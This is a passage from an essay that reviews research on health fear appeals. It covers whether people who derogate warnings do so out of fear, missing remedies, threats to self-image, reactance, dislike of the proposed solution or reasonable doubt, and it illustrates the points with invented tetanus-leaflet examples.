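Separate scores would still not show whether a complaint is defensive, because a message can deserve a low rating. Dillard and colleagues faced a similar problem with denial, which they define as an unrealistically low estimate of one's risk. They left it out of the Ebola survey because, according to public health sources, a person who saw virtually no chance of catching Ebola was correct.

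Yet they kept the derogation items, which asked whether the media had blown the issue out of proportion, whether people were overreacting, and whether the government was making too big a deal of it. Someone might agree with all three just because they knew how small the risk was. That person could be wrong, since a government may have good reason to make a big deal of a disease that few people will catch, but their agreement shows only that they thought the alarm was excessive.

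The survey's questions about emotion don't settle the matter. They covered anger, sadness, contentment and hope, but not fear. People who derogated more tended to be more content (a correlation of 0.28), more hopeful (0.21) and slightly angrier (0.17). Dismissing the news may have calmed them, as fear control is supposed to do, or they may have been calm all along because they thought the danger was small.

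The tanning study has a similar problem, although it includes denial. In one item, people say that their chances of suffering any negative effects from tanning are essentially zero. That is accurate for someone who has never used a tanning bed, and more than half the sample did not consider themselves indoor tanners. Dillard and colleagues acknowledge that many respondents had no real reason to be defensive. They also criticise the habit, which they trace to Leventhal, of treating following the health professional's advice as adaptive and almost everything else as maladaptive.

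Some definitions assume that the person responding is biased. Blumberg describes counterargument as a biased assessment, but a questionnaire usually records only that a person disagreed, so the bias needs separate evidence. Even evidence of bias doesn't make the criticism false. "Defensive" describes why a person makes a complaint, and a frightened student who accuses a leaflet of exaggerating may be right.

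Witte's questionnaire includes "confound checks" that ask whether the message was accurate, objective and well argued, so that a researcher can notice if one version is simply written worse. This safeguard is only partial, because someone who thinks a message is overblown is unlikely to call it accurate, so the check and the measure of derogation partly record the same opinion. Witte also treats low ratings of a message's accuracy, quality and evidence as signs of defensiveness in themselves, so those ratings can't also be used to test whether the message was badly written.

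### Evidence that criticism is defensive

Researchers can help separate defensiveness from fair criticism of weak evidence by giving the same message to people who have different amounts to lose. In a 1987 study by Kunda, people read that coffee increases the risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee responded defensively, but men who drank as heavily did not. If poor evidence were the reason, both sexes should have objected. The comparison isn't perfect, since women may know more about the disease, but it is much better than the women's ratings alone.

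Researchers can also try to reduce defensiveness and see whether the criticism goes away. In self-affirmation, people think about something they value in themselves, such as a personal quality, before they read a threatening message. The exercise gives them no information about the danger or the evidence. In *Don't derogate this message* (2009), people at risk of type 2 diabetes derogated information about the disease less after self-affirmation, and more of them took an online risk test. At least some of the criticism therefore came from something other than the quality of the information.

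Harris and Hadden (2020), in *Are your clients being defensive?*, advise health workers that self-affirmation can make people more likely to accept a strong message but also more likely to reject a weak one. In *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, Good, Harris and colleagues (2014) argue that it can have this effect on teenagers. If so, some people reject a message because they are less defensive. On average, self-affirmation only slightly improved how effective people thought the messages were. It also worked best among people to whom the message was less relevant, which is odd if its purpose is to calm those with most to fear.

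Neither method tests whether a missing remedy makes people attack a warning. For that, a study needs a comparison group that receives the same claim with a remedy. It also needs a check on the claim itself. The university clinic could print four tetanus leaflets. Two describe the disease accurately, and two falsely state that most gardeners will catch it. One of each pair mentions the free injection. The clinic hands them out at random and asks whether the account of the disease is exaggerated. The percentages who say yes might look like this (the figures are invented):

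| | Mentions the injection | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate account | 10% | 25% |
| False account | 50% | 65% |

Leaving out the injection raises the derogation rate by 15 percentage points, and including the false statement raises it by 40. A researcher who tested only the leaflet with the false statement and no injection would find that 65% of readers derogated it, and might attribute all of that derogation to fear.

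The question has to be about the disease, because both leaflets in each pair describe it identically. If the clinic asked whether the leaflet was manipulative or irresponsible, even a calm reader could reasonably say yes, because it frightens people without offering them help. In a real study, the researcher would also need to assess how accurate and well argued the leaflets were before using them. Doctors could check the facts, and students who have already had the injection could judge the arguments, since they have little to fear.

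Even the 15 points would not show that fear was responsible. Readers might expect a competent clinic to mention the vaccine, and trust the rest of the leaflet less when it doesn't. The study therefore needs a measure of fear, such as Witte's questions about how frightened, tense or nervous a message made people feel. It should ask them soon after students read about the disease, because a student who has dismissed the leaflet may no longer be afraid. If fear is responsible, it should be higher at that point among students whose leaflet leaves out the vaccine, and the most frightened students should be the most likely to complain later.

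This would be good evidence about the group, but it would not identify the defensive readers. Of every 100 students who received the accurate leaflet without the injection, 25 called it exaggerated. About 10 of them would probably have said so anyway, but we can't tell which 10 because all 25 ticked the same box.

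## Do experiments find more derogation when efficacy is missing?

The clinic with the tetanus leaflets could test whether students complain more when a leaflet doesn't mention the injection. To test the extended parallel process model, it would also have to vary the threat, because the model predicts derogation only from people who feel threatened. The clinic would need a mild leaflet and an alarming one, each in versions with and without mention of the injection. If the model is right, most of the derogation should come from students who get the alarming leaflet that doesn't mention the injection.

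The table gives invented percentages of students who call the account of tetanus exaggerated. One column shows what would happen if the model were right, and the other if fear played no part and some students thought less of any leaflet that described a disease without mentioning the vaccine.

| Leaflet | The model is right | Students dislike any incomplete leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, with the injection | 10% | 10% |
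| Mild, without it | 10% | 20% |
| Alarming, with the injection | 10% | 10% |
| Alarming, without it | 30% | 20% |
| **Both leaflets with the injection** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Both leaflets without it** | **20%** | **20%** |

The bottom two rows are the same in both columns. A researcher who looked only at these rows would find that low efficacy goes with derogation, and could not tell which explanation was correct. The two columns differ in the interaction between threat and efficacy:

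interaction = (alarming without − alarming with) − (mild without − mild with)

This is (30 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 20 percentage points if the model is right, and (20 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 0 if students dislike any incomplete leaflet.

From a survey alone, the clinic could not tell whether low perceived efficacy causes derogation. A student who has decided that the clinic is scaremongering will probably also doubt what it says about the vaccine, so her derogation could be causing her low perceived efficacy. Or a general distrust of doctors could cause both. Assigning the leaflets at random rules out both explanations.

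### Experiments that measured rejection

Few experiments have tested whether derogation increases when efficacy is missing. The best known is Witte's 1994 experiment on AIDS prevention, which researchers generally consider the seminal test of the model, according to Radboud University's *A multilab replication of Witte*. Witte concluded that a message with both threat and efficacy produces danger control, while a threat without efficacy produces defensive fear control. Radboud University has started a project to repeat the experiment in several laboratories to find out how large the effect is and what its limits are. A replication would be useful because Witte's 1995 chapter, also on AIDS messages, reported no extra derogation among students whose threat scores outweighed their efficacy scores.

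The broadest support for the prediction comes from Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*. They combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that people react most defensively to strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages, and that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages change behaviour most. The model predicts this pattern, but Witte and Allen grouped several defensive reactions together, so the pattern may not hold for derogation specifically.

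Witte and Allen's method also leaves room for other explanations. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, explain that Witte and Allen sorted messages into four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy, then compared them using ordinary analysis of variance. They did not use the version designed for meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. Messages from different experiments can also differ in ways besides threat and efficacy. If more of the low-efficacy messages were about smoking, for example, the audience might have been defensive because they smoked.

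Quick, LaVoie and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Mechanisms Underlying Fear-Control in the Extended Parallel Process Model*, tested whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. They showed people print advertisements about hearing loss caused by noise, or about a made-up "Trepidosis virus". The virus is a good choice of topic because nobody can already know how to avoid it. The researchers measured reactance and message minimisation, which is close to derogation. They found partial support for a model in which threat and efficacy have separate, additive effects, and no support for one in which they interact.

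For both topics, however, people who saw the high-efficacy advertisements felt less threat to their freedom. Those who felt their freedom was threatened showed more reactance, and those who showed more reactance played down the message more. A good remedy might therefore reduce derogation by making a warning sound less like an order, though this is not the reason Witte gave for including a remedy.

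*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes an experiment even closer to the two original tetanus leaflets, using a Red Cross online course on chronic illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. The participants were 230 adults, mostly Mexican, who each had at least one unhealthy habit. Everyone watched videos about the harm their own habits could do. For 79 of them, that was the whole course. The others also learned that the illnesses are preventable and received practical advice, including how to do squats and how to judge a serving of vegetables. To measure denial, the experimenters asked, among other things, whether the information "has been exaggerated". Other researchers would call agreement with this derogation.

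They found no significant differences between the versions of the course. Participants who reported higher efficacy showed more denial, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of efficacy caused denial. But answers to the denial questions were not very consistent with one another, and the sample was designed to detect a medium effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Most adults also probably know already that exercise and vegetables are good for them. Participants who saw only the frightening videos may therefore have thought of the remedy themselves, in which case the experiment did not create the situation that the theory is about.

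### What the surveys add

In a survey from the start of the pandemic, derogation was associated with low efficacy. Roberto, Zhou and Lu, in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed students at a university in the south-western United States in early April 2020 and analysed the answers of the 164 who completed a second survey a month later. The threat was COVID-19 and the recommended response was social distancing. Students who had less confidence in social distancing were more likely to call online information about the virus exaggerated and to tune it out. More frightened students were no more likely to derogate the information.

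The model's variables explained 55% of the variation in students' avoidance but only 20% of the variation in their derogation. Most of the variation in derogation therefore came from something else, perhaps politics or trust in the media. The students rated their efficacy and the information in the same questionnaire, so the survey can't show which came first. The analysis also tested threat and efficacy as separate influences, so it did not show whether low efficacy mattered more for students who felt threatened.

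Witte's model proposes that fear makes people reject a message, and that their thoughts about efficacy have no separate connection with rejection. A direct link between low efficacy and derogation therefore counts against the model's explanation of derogation, even though it seems to be some of the strongest evidence for the general idea that people without a remedy derogate warnings. Roberto and colleagues report Popova's tally of the studies that had tested the proposition about efficacy by 2012: three supported it, four contradicted it, and the rest were mixed.

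In *The EPPM put to the test*, Jansen, Ooms and Hoeks (2015) examined four of the model's propositions by correlating the answers of 116 people. Most of the relationships they found differed from the model's claims. Threat was unrelated to people's intentions, and fear did not influence the fear control responses. Like the COVID-19 survey, their analysis provides little evidence about the critical combination of high threat and low efficacy, which needs to be tested in an experiment.

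### Does a warning without a remedy backfire?

Far more experiments test whether people follow a warning's advice than whether they attack the warning. Reviewers have long disagreed about what the experiments on following advice show. Some think that a warning without efficacy pushes people away from the advice, and others think that it only persuades them less. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) calls the first view the strong hypothesis and the second the weak hypothesis.

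Both sides report their results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. A positive *d* means that the stronger warning moved people towards the advice, and a negative *d* means that it backfired. If *d* is 0.3, a randomly chosen person from the group with the stronger warning will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if *d* is zero.

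Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that earlier reviews had been inconclusive because they included unsuitable experiments. Their own review included only experiments that tested all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, not just attitudes or intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advised against threatening messages unless pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

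What did threat do when efficacy was low? The two published effects allow a rough answer, because the differences between four group averages have to be consistent with one another. Write *T* for the effect of threat and *E* for the effect of efficacy:

*T*<sub>low efficacy</sub> = *T*<sub>high efficacy</sub> − *E*<sub>high threat</sub> + *E*<sub>low threat</sub>

= 0.31 − 0.71 + *E*<sub>low threat</sub>

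= −0.40 + *E*<sub>low threat</sub>

If efficacy had no effect under low threat, then threat had an effect of −0.40 under low efficacy, a backfire larger than the benefit under high efficacy. If threat instead had no effect under low efficacy, then efficacy had an effect of 0.40 under low threat. At least one of the two supposedly absent effects was therefore different from zero in the data, although not by enough to rule out chance. (These figures are approximate, since averages from a meta-analysis do not always add up exactly.) Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the review as one that found negative effects, but six studies leave too much uncertainty to tell whether threat really backfired.

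Later experiments with a similar design have not produced the interaction. In *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019), experimenters gave college students messages about influenza with high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and found out thirty days later who had been vaccinated. As intended, students reported more fear after the high-threat messages and more efficacy after the high-efficacy ones. Efficacy improved their attitudes and intentions at both levels of threat, but neither threat nor efficacy changed how many got the vaccine.

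Richmond, Sharpe and Menzies (2022), in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, gave 375 people versions of a COVID-19 news article that varied in threat and efficacy. The threatening versions made readers feel more threatened, but neither they nor the versions meant to raise self-efficacy increased readers' intentions to take precautions such as keeping their distance. Readers had already heard months of warnings and advice about the virus, so one more article may not have told them much. A meta-analysis by de Hoog and colleagues (2007) also found only small, nonsignificant interactions between threat and response efficacy, from 0.09 to 0.14.

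### The larger meta-analysis

Tannenbaum and colleagues cast a much wider net. They included experiments that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour and did not require them to vary efficacy. This gave them 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved people towards the advice (*d* = 0.29). They then separated the messages that contained an efficacy statement, which assured people that the response works or that they could carry it out, from those that did not:

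| Message | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

The effect was about half as large without an efficacy statement, but still clearly positive. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the weak hypothesis is right and the strong one wrong, and that nobody has identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

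The figures show that warnings without an efficacy statement do not backfire on average, but some individual results are negative, so some of these warnings may still backfire. The table covers six of the articles in the collection that tested the effect of threat separately at low and high efficacy. They are by Smalec and Klingle, Smerecnik and Ruiter, Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues, Muthusamy and colleagues, Ordoñana and colleagues, and Wurtele and Maddux. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated the effects.

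| Experiment | How the low-efficacy version treated the remedy | People per estimate | Effect of threat, low efficacy | Effect of threat, high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle, bulimia | Warned that asking for help would be difficult | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter, HIV | Warned that condoms can fail | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues, breast cancer | Called self-examination difficult and less effective | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
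| Muthusamy and colleagues, HIV | Left out the efficacy message | 124 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Ordoñana and colleagues, tetanus | Left out the efficacy message | 45 to 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Wurtele and Maddux, exercise | Left out the efficacy message | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In the first three experiments, the low-efficacy message cast doubt on the remedy, and the stronger threat pushed people slightly or considerably away from the advice. In the other three, the message left out any assurance about the remedy. The stronger threat backfired a little in one of these, and in the other two it worked at least as well without the assurance as with it. One of those two was about tetanus, and people who read the frightening message responded much the same with or without an efficacy statement.

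The results fit the idea that warnings backfire when they tell people the remedy is poor, but not when they don't mention one, though the evidence is too limited to conclude this. There are only six experiments, and most of the estimates rest on a few dozen people. Even the −0.60 for bulimia could be due to chance, since it comes from 22 people.

Bigsby and Albarracín examined the same distinction in a larger set of experiments. They thought reviewers had been wrong to equate a message that disparages the remedy with one that omits it. They collected 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, and coded separately whether each message supported, undermined or ignored response efficacy and self-efficacy. Their outcomes were intentions and behaviour.

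Even fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons. Those that cast doubt on people's ability to carry it out had an average effect of 0.09 across 10 comparisons, which could be due to chance. There were few comparisons of either kind, perhaps because experimenters think it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín also suspect that some experimenters write a better message for the frightening condition than for the comparison group. If so, the better writing accounts for part of the positive effects and makes a backfire harder to detect.

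### Which kind of efficacy matters?

In Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, the only information that made fear appeals more effective was a statement that the recommended response works. The average effect was 0.35 with such a statement and 0.18 without any information on response efficacy. Telling people that they were capable of the response had no detectable added effect. For the clinic, this would mean that the leaflet's sentence about the injection preventing tetanus matters more than the opening hours.

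Most of these comparisons are between different experiments, which may differ in other respects. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore also analysed 19 comparisons from experiments that varied efficacy within the same experiment, using only people who received the more frightening message. Efficacy information increased intentions and behaviour by 0.79. This is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for efficacy under high threat, although the two reviews disagree about much else. The effect was about the same whether the added information covered response efficacy alone (0.73) or both kinds of efficacy (0.81).

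The evidence that self-efficacy makes no difference is weaker than it looks. Only one article in the collection, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy on its own, and telling people "it'll be easy" may not make many of them feel capable. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014) included only interventions that had changed people's beliefs, though it covered risk warnings in general, not only fear appeals. Interventions that raised only the belief that the response works had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.98 for those that also raised self-efficacy. Feeling capable may therefore matter a good deal.

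The credibility of the source can matter as much as the remedy. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada on syphilis testing, also in the collection of Tannenbaum and colleagues, the effect of threat varied as follows:

| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Low efficacy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| High efficacy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Raising efficacy increased the effect by 0.50 with the less credible source and by 0.31 with the more credible one. Raising credibility increased it by 0.77 when efficacy was low and by 0.58 when it was high. The effect was negative only when efficacy and credibility were both low. Each estimate comes from 76 people, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that people may reject a frightening message because of who sent it.

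### Two readings of the evidence

The dispute sharpened in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, which called confidence in fear appeals a "false belief". They criticised research on frightening pictures on cigarette packets, among other work. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, an evaluation of an injury-prevention programme, they found the positive results unconvincing because the researchers had not taken self-efficacy into account. Malouff, in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises the argument as being that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting, so there is no good reason to expect the pictures to work on them.

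At least seven replies followed. Malouff agreed that experiments are valuable, but other critics objected that Kok and colleagues had taken a one-sided view of the literature. White and Albarracín wrote one of the replies, and Albarracín also co-wrote the two large meta-analyses that found positive effects. Kok, Peters and Ruiter had written the 2013 review together. The exchange was therefore partly between two groups of researchers defending their own reviews.

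Both groups can be right about their own data because they compared different things. Peters and colleagues examined the effects of low efficacy, while Tannenbaum and colleagues examined the effects of messages without an efficacy statement. Readers who already know of a remedy may not have low efficacy, even if the message doesn't mention one. Many of the messages in the larger meta-analysis were about smoking, dental hygiene, driving or sexually transmitted diseases, and most of their readers probably had some idea of what to do.

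The positive average effect of threat in messages without an efficacy statement (0.21) could include a minority of readers on whom the messages backfired. A rough calculation can use 0.31, the effect in the high-efficacy groups of Peters and colleagues, as the effect on readers who already know a workable response. If threat has no effect on the other readers, the average is 0.21 when about two thirds of readers know a response (0.31 × 0.68 = 0.21). If it has an effect of −0.40 on the others, the average is 0.21 when about six in seven know one (0.31 × 0.86 − 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.21). Either proportion seems plausible for toothbrushing or seat belts.

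The calculation is only an illustration, since Peters and colleagues measured behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly had data on attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying the average of 0.21 to unfamiliar dangers. If hardly any readers know what to do, the low-efficacy results are more relevant, but they come from the fewest studies.

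### Persuasion and derogation at the same time

Suppose 100 students read the alarming leaflet without the injection and then rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they are to ask a doctor about tetanus. Compared with how they would have answered after a mild leaflet, 40 are one point more willing and 45 are unchanged. The other 15 think the clinic is trying to scare them and are one point less willing. The average rises by a quarter of a point, and a meta-analyst would count the leaflet as a success. The average would rise by the same amount if 25 students were one point more willing, 75 were unchanged, and nobody thought ill of the clinic. A health department might reasonably be satisfied with either result, but anyone who wants to explain hostility to warnings needs to know whether 15 students reacted against the clinic or none did.

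A backfire would not prove that people had derogated the message either. Some students might believe the whole leaflet, conclude that they are helpless, and give up on doctors, which would lower the average even though these students had not criticized the clinic.

People can object to a warning and still follow it. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a study by Cho and colleagues of smokers' reactance to cigarette warning labels in four countries. Smokers who reacted more angrily were slightly more likely to try to quit. The labels may have annoyed them because they were hard to dismiss, or smokers already thinking of quitting may have paid more attention to the labels and so been more annoyed by them.

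Stern cited Chu's 1966 experiment as evidence that frightened people react defensively when the solution is ineffective. Tannenbaum and colleagues also included the experiment in their analysis, where it counts in favour of fear appeals. Even the 240 people in the low-efficacy group were more likely to act when the threat was stronger (*d* = 0.36), although the effect was much larger in the high-efficacy group (1.71). If both accounts of the experiment are accurate, the stronger warning made people with a poor remedy more defensive and more likely to take it.

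## Is it fear that makes people attack the message?

Even if people derogate a warning more when it offers no good remedy, fear may not be the reason. Suppose five gardeners read the clinic's alarming tetanus leaflet with the paragraph on the injection removed, and all five call it exaggerated. Alice is frightened and can't think of anything to do. Ben is proud of working with his bare hands and dislikes the suggestion that this is foolish. Chloe feels that the clinic is telling her to give up her garden. Dan opposes vaccines and suspects that the clinic is about to recommend one. Emma has gardened for forty years and has never met anyone who had tetanus.

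Only Alice is in fear control. If the clinic added the paragraph about the injection, she would probably stop complaining. Ben might stop too, because a vaccinated gardener can go on working without gloves. Chloe would be more annoyed if the paragraph sounded like an order, and Dan would complain more because it would confirm his suspicion. Emma would still think that the leaflet exaggerates, although she might wonder why a clinic would offer free injections against a disease that hardly anyone gets.

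### Protecting a habit or a self-image

Most people like to think of themselves as sensible. A warning about something they do every day implies that they aren't, and they can protect their self-image either by changing the habit or by finding fault with the warning. On this account, the hurt comes from the implied criticism, so people with the habit should derogate the warning even if they know how to avoid the danger.

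Liberman and Chaiken tested this in 1992 with an article that linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it described as a precursor to breast cancer. Like Kunda, they found that women who drank coffee were less willing to accept the link than women who didn't. The coffee drinkers were also more critical of the parts that linked caffeine to cancer when reading the article. They examined the article with a bias rather than looking away from it, as someone trying to forget a danger might.

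Coffee drinkers and other women may differ in what they already know about coffee. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, describe an earlier experiment that avoids this problem. Jemmott and colleagues invented an enzyme deficiency and led some people to believe they had it. Those people rated the deficiency as less serious than the others did. Nobody could have known about it beforehand, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference. Neither can a habit, but fear might, since people who have just been told they have a medical condition may well be afraid.

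Sherman and colleagues reasoned that if coffee drinkers were protecting their self-image, they would have less need to do so after bolstering it in some other way. They recruited 60 female students at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. The women ranked five kinds of values (social, political, religious, theoretical and aesthetic) by how much they mattered to them, then read Liberman and Chaiken's article. Afterwards, about half of them filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked highest, which was the self-affirmation. The others filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked lowest. All the women then answered two questions on nine-point scales: whether caffeine is associated with the disease, and how important it is for women to cut down. The averages were:

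| Acceptance of the article's conclusions | No self-affirmation | Self-affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 4.15 | 7.23 |
| Other women | 6.22 | 5.81 |

Without self-affirmation, the coffee drinkers were much more sceptical than the other women. With it, they were less sceptical and expected to cut down on caffeine far more (6.10, compared with 2.73 for coffee drinkers without self-affirmation).

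The self-affirmation, a questionnaire about art or religion, raised acceptance of the warning among coffee drinkers by three points. It taught them nothing about how to consume less caffeine, which all the women already knew how to do. This is good evidence that people can reject a warning even when the remedy is obvious, and that something other than a remedy can make them accept it.

The study by Sherman and colleagues does not rule out fear, because they did not measure it. The self-affirmation made the women feel better about themselves but did not improve their mood, so it probably didn't work by cheering them up. But it may have made the coffee drinkers more confident that they could give up coffee. Witte would call this confidence self-efficacy, and if it did increase, her model could explain the result.

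There is also evidence that defensiveness can lower perceived efficacy, a possibility that surveys do not rule out. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, which also covers messages about caffeine, reports that people for whom a message was highly relevant fixated on the threatening information. As a result, they thought the harm was less severe and had less confidence in the remedy and in themselves.

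Sherman and colleagues also asked the women to list the thoughts they had while reading, such as the criticism that the study was poor because it had no control group. The balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts hardly differed between the four groups, so self-affirmation made coffee drinkers accept the conclusion without making them noticeably less critical of the article. Among women who had affirmed a value, those with more favourable thoughts accepted the conclusion more (a correlation of 0.46), while among the rest there was almost no relationship (0.09). Sherman and colleagues took this to mean that the women without self-affirmation were being defensive, since their rejection had little to do with what they thought of the article. But with only about 30 women in each group, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

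The article's content was also false, as the experimenter explained at the end. The coffee drinkers who rejected it were right, whatever their motive, and self-affirmation made the others more likely to believe something untrue. Good and colleagues note that researchers in this field have generally tried to use information that an objective reader would accept. Greater acceptance of such information is a sign of less bias, but greater acceptance of a false article may only be a sign of less resistance.

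In a second experiment, Sherman and colleagues used an accurate warning and measured behaviour. They showed 61 sexually active students a twelve-minute film in which six people described living with AIDS. An earlier study had found that a similar film made sexually experienced students think they were at less risk and virgins think they were at more. Before the film, some students spent five minutes writing about the value that mattered most to them. The others wrote about why a value they had ranked ninth might matter to the average student. Afterwards, students in both groups could buy condoms for ten cents each. Those who had affirmed a value saw themselves as at greater risk and bought condoms more often.

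### Resisting pressure

Reactance does not require a frightening message. An order to use less water can provoke it in someone who has never worried about drought. If reactance explains derogation, then people who feel pressured should criticize the message most, and they should be angry rather than afraid.

In an online experiment reported in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024) independently varied how threatening an appeal made climate change seem and whether it called for individuals to act or for a change in policy. They measured reactance, support for action on climate change, and willingness to discuss it with others. The more threatening versions caused more fear, as intended, but it was the appeals to individuals that made people feel their freedom was under threat and provoked more reactance. The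 level of threat and the type of appeal did not interact significantly on any of the measures.

Appeals for individual action provoked more reactance than appeals for a change in policy. We would expect the opposite if people turn against a warning because it leaves them with nothing to do, since anyone can drive less without waiting for the government to act. People may also have thought that individual action would achieve little. Both types of appeal recommended something, so the experiment can't show whether either would provoke more reactance than a warning that recommends nothing.

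A warning with no recommendation might still provoke some reactance. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, in *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, trace reactance to threats to people's freedom to think as well as to act. A leaflet that presses readers to accept a frightening conclusion could threaten that freedom to think, so Chloe could resent it even if the clinic hasn't asked her to do anything.

Adding an action does not always increase reactance either. Quick and colleagues found that a better remedy can make people feel less pressured. They also found that, among people who saw the advertisements about hearing loss, the more frightened ones felt a greater threat to their freedom. Fear might therefore lead to derogation through reactance, a different route from the one Witte proposed. But more frightened people also had more favourable attitudes to the advice about both hearing loss and the fictitious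 virus, so fear does not seem to have turned them against the message overall.

### Disliking the remedy

Dan objects to the vaccine, and rejecting the danger is a way to avoid getting it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people often deny a problem because they dislike the solution. In their account, Republicans in the United States are more sceptical about climate change than Democrats because the best-known solutions, such as taxes and regulation, conflict with what many Republicans believe about government.

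Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy of regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others evaluated one that relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. Finally, they all said how much they thought temperatures would rise. When the policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans expected a rise at least as large as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy.

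A person who expects a smaller rise is in effect calling the statement exaggerated, so this comes close to measuring message derogation. The statement was the same in both cases, so reading about a tax gave Republicans no more reason to fear a rise of 3.2 degrees or to doubt the science. As Campbell put it, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern among people with liberal views on gun control. These people were more likely to play down the frequency of violent burglaries when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. This makes it harder to attribute the climate result to a general hostility to science among conservatives. It also favors solution aversion over fear control as an explanation, because solution aversion predicts which people will deny which problem.

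But the gap of 33 percentage points may be an overestimate. No experiment in the series that Duke Today describes had more than 188 participants, and only some of those were Republicans. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans and found smaller effects. Campbell and Kay were among its co-authors. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between supporters of different parties. The megastudy measured attitudes and behaviour rather than belief in a particular forecast, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the comparison is a reason for caution.

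Another difficulty is that both versions of the climate experiment proposed a policy. Without a group that read no policy proposal, we can't tell whether regulation made Republicans more sceptical or the free market made them less so. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, began instead with issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ. In four experiments, they paired these issues with a solution that one side favoured, and the two sides' views then diverged. Kafka and colleagues' explanation is that people who dislike a solution deny that the problem is severe, and people who like it exaggerate the problem.

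Solution aversion can also affect reactions to a warning that mentions no solution. A Republican who reads that the planet is warming may think of a carbon tax and reject the warning for that reason. If the same warning also recommended a technology he liked, he might accept it. An experimenter would then see derogation fall when the message included an action, as the extended parallel process model predicts, even though fear played no part in the change.

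### Doubting the claim

Emma is calm and has nothing against vaccines. She thinks the leaflet is wrong, and because she thinks it is wrong, she also trusts the clinic less. This need not be a bias. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, explain it with a model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin. Let *r* be the probability, before hearing the claim, that the source is reliable, and *h* the probability that the claim is true. After the source makes the claim, the probability that it is reliable becomes

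*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)/2)

Suppose the leaflet falsely states that most gardeners will catch tetanus. Emma at first thinks it 70% likely that the clinic is reliable and 10% likely that such a claim is true. After she reads the leaflet, the probability that the clinic is reliable falls to

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15) = 0.32

However, her belief in the claim rises from 10% to about 39%. There is a 32% chance that the clinic is reliable, in which case the claim is true, and a 68% chance that it isn't, in which case the claim is as likely as before (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.10 ≈ 0.39). A perfectly rational reader who feels no emotion can therefore think much worse of a source and still move towards its conclusion.

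If the clinic mentions the injection and Emma sees no connection between it and how common tetanus is, both figures stay the same. If she takes the free injections as a sign that doctors worry about the disease, and so initially gives the claim a 20% chance, her trust in the clinic falls only to 48%.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason in this direction. In one experiment, 131 people read about several sources and rated each one's reliability from 0 to 10. One source was Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. People then read that Michael had recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough, and rated him again. On average, expected claims raised a source's rating by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 other people, expected claims had much the same effect, but unexpected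 ones lowered the rating by only 0.20, too little to be sure they had any effect.

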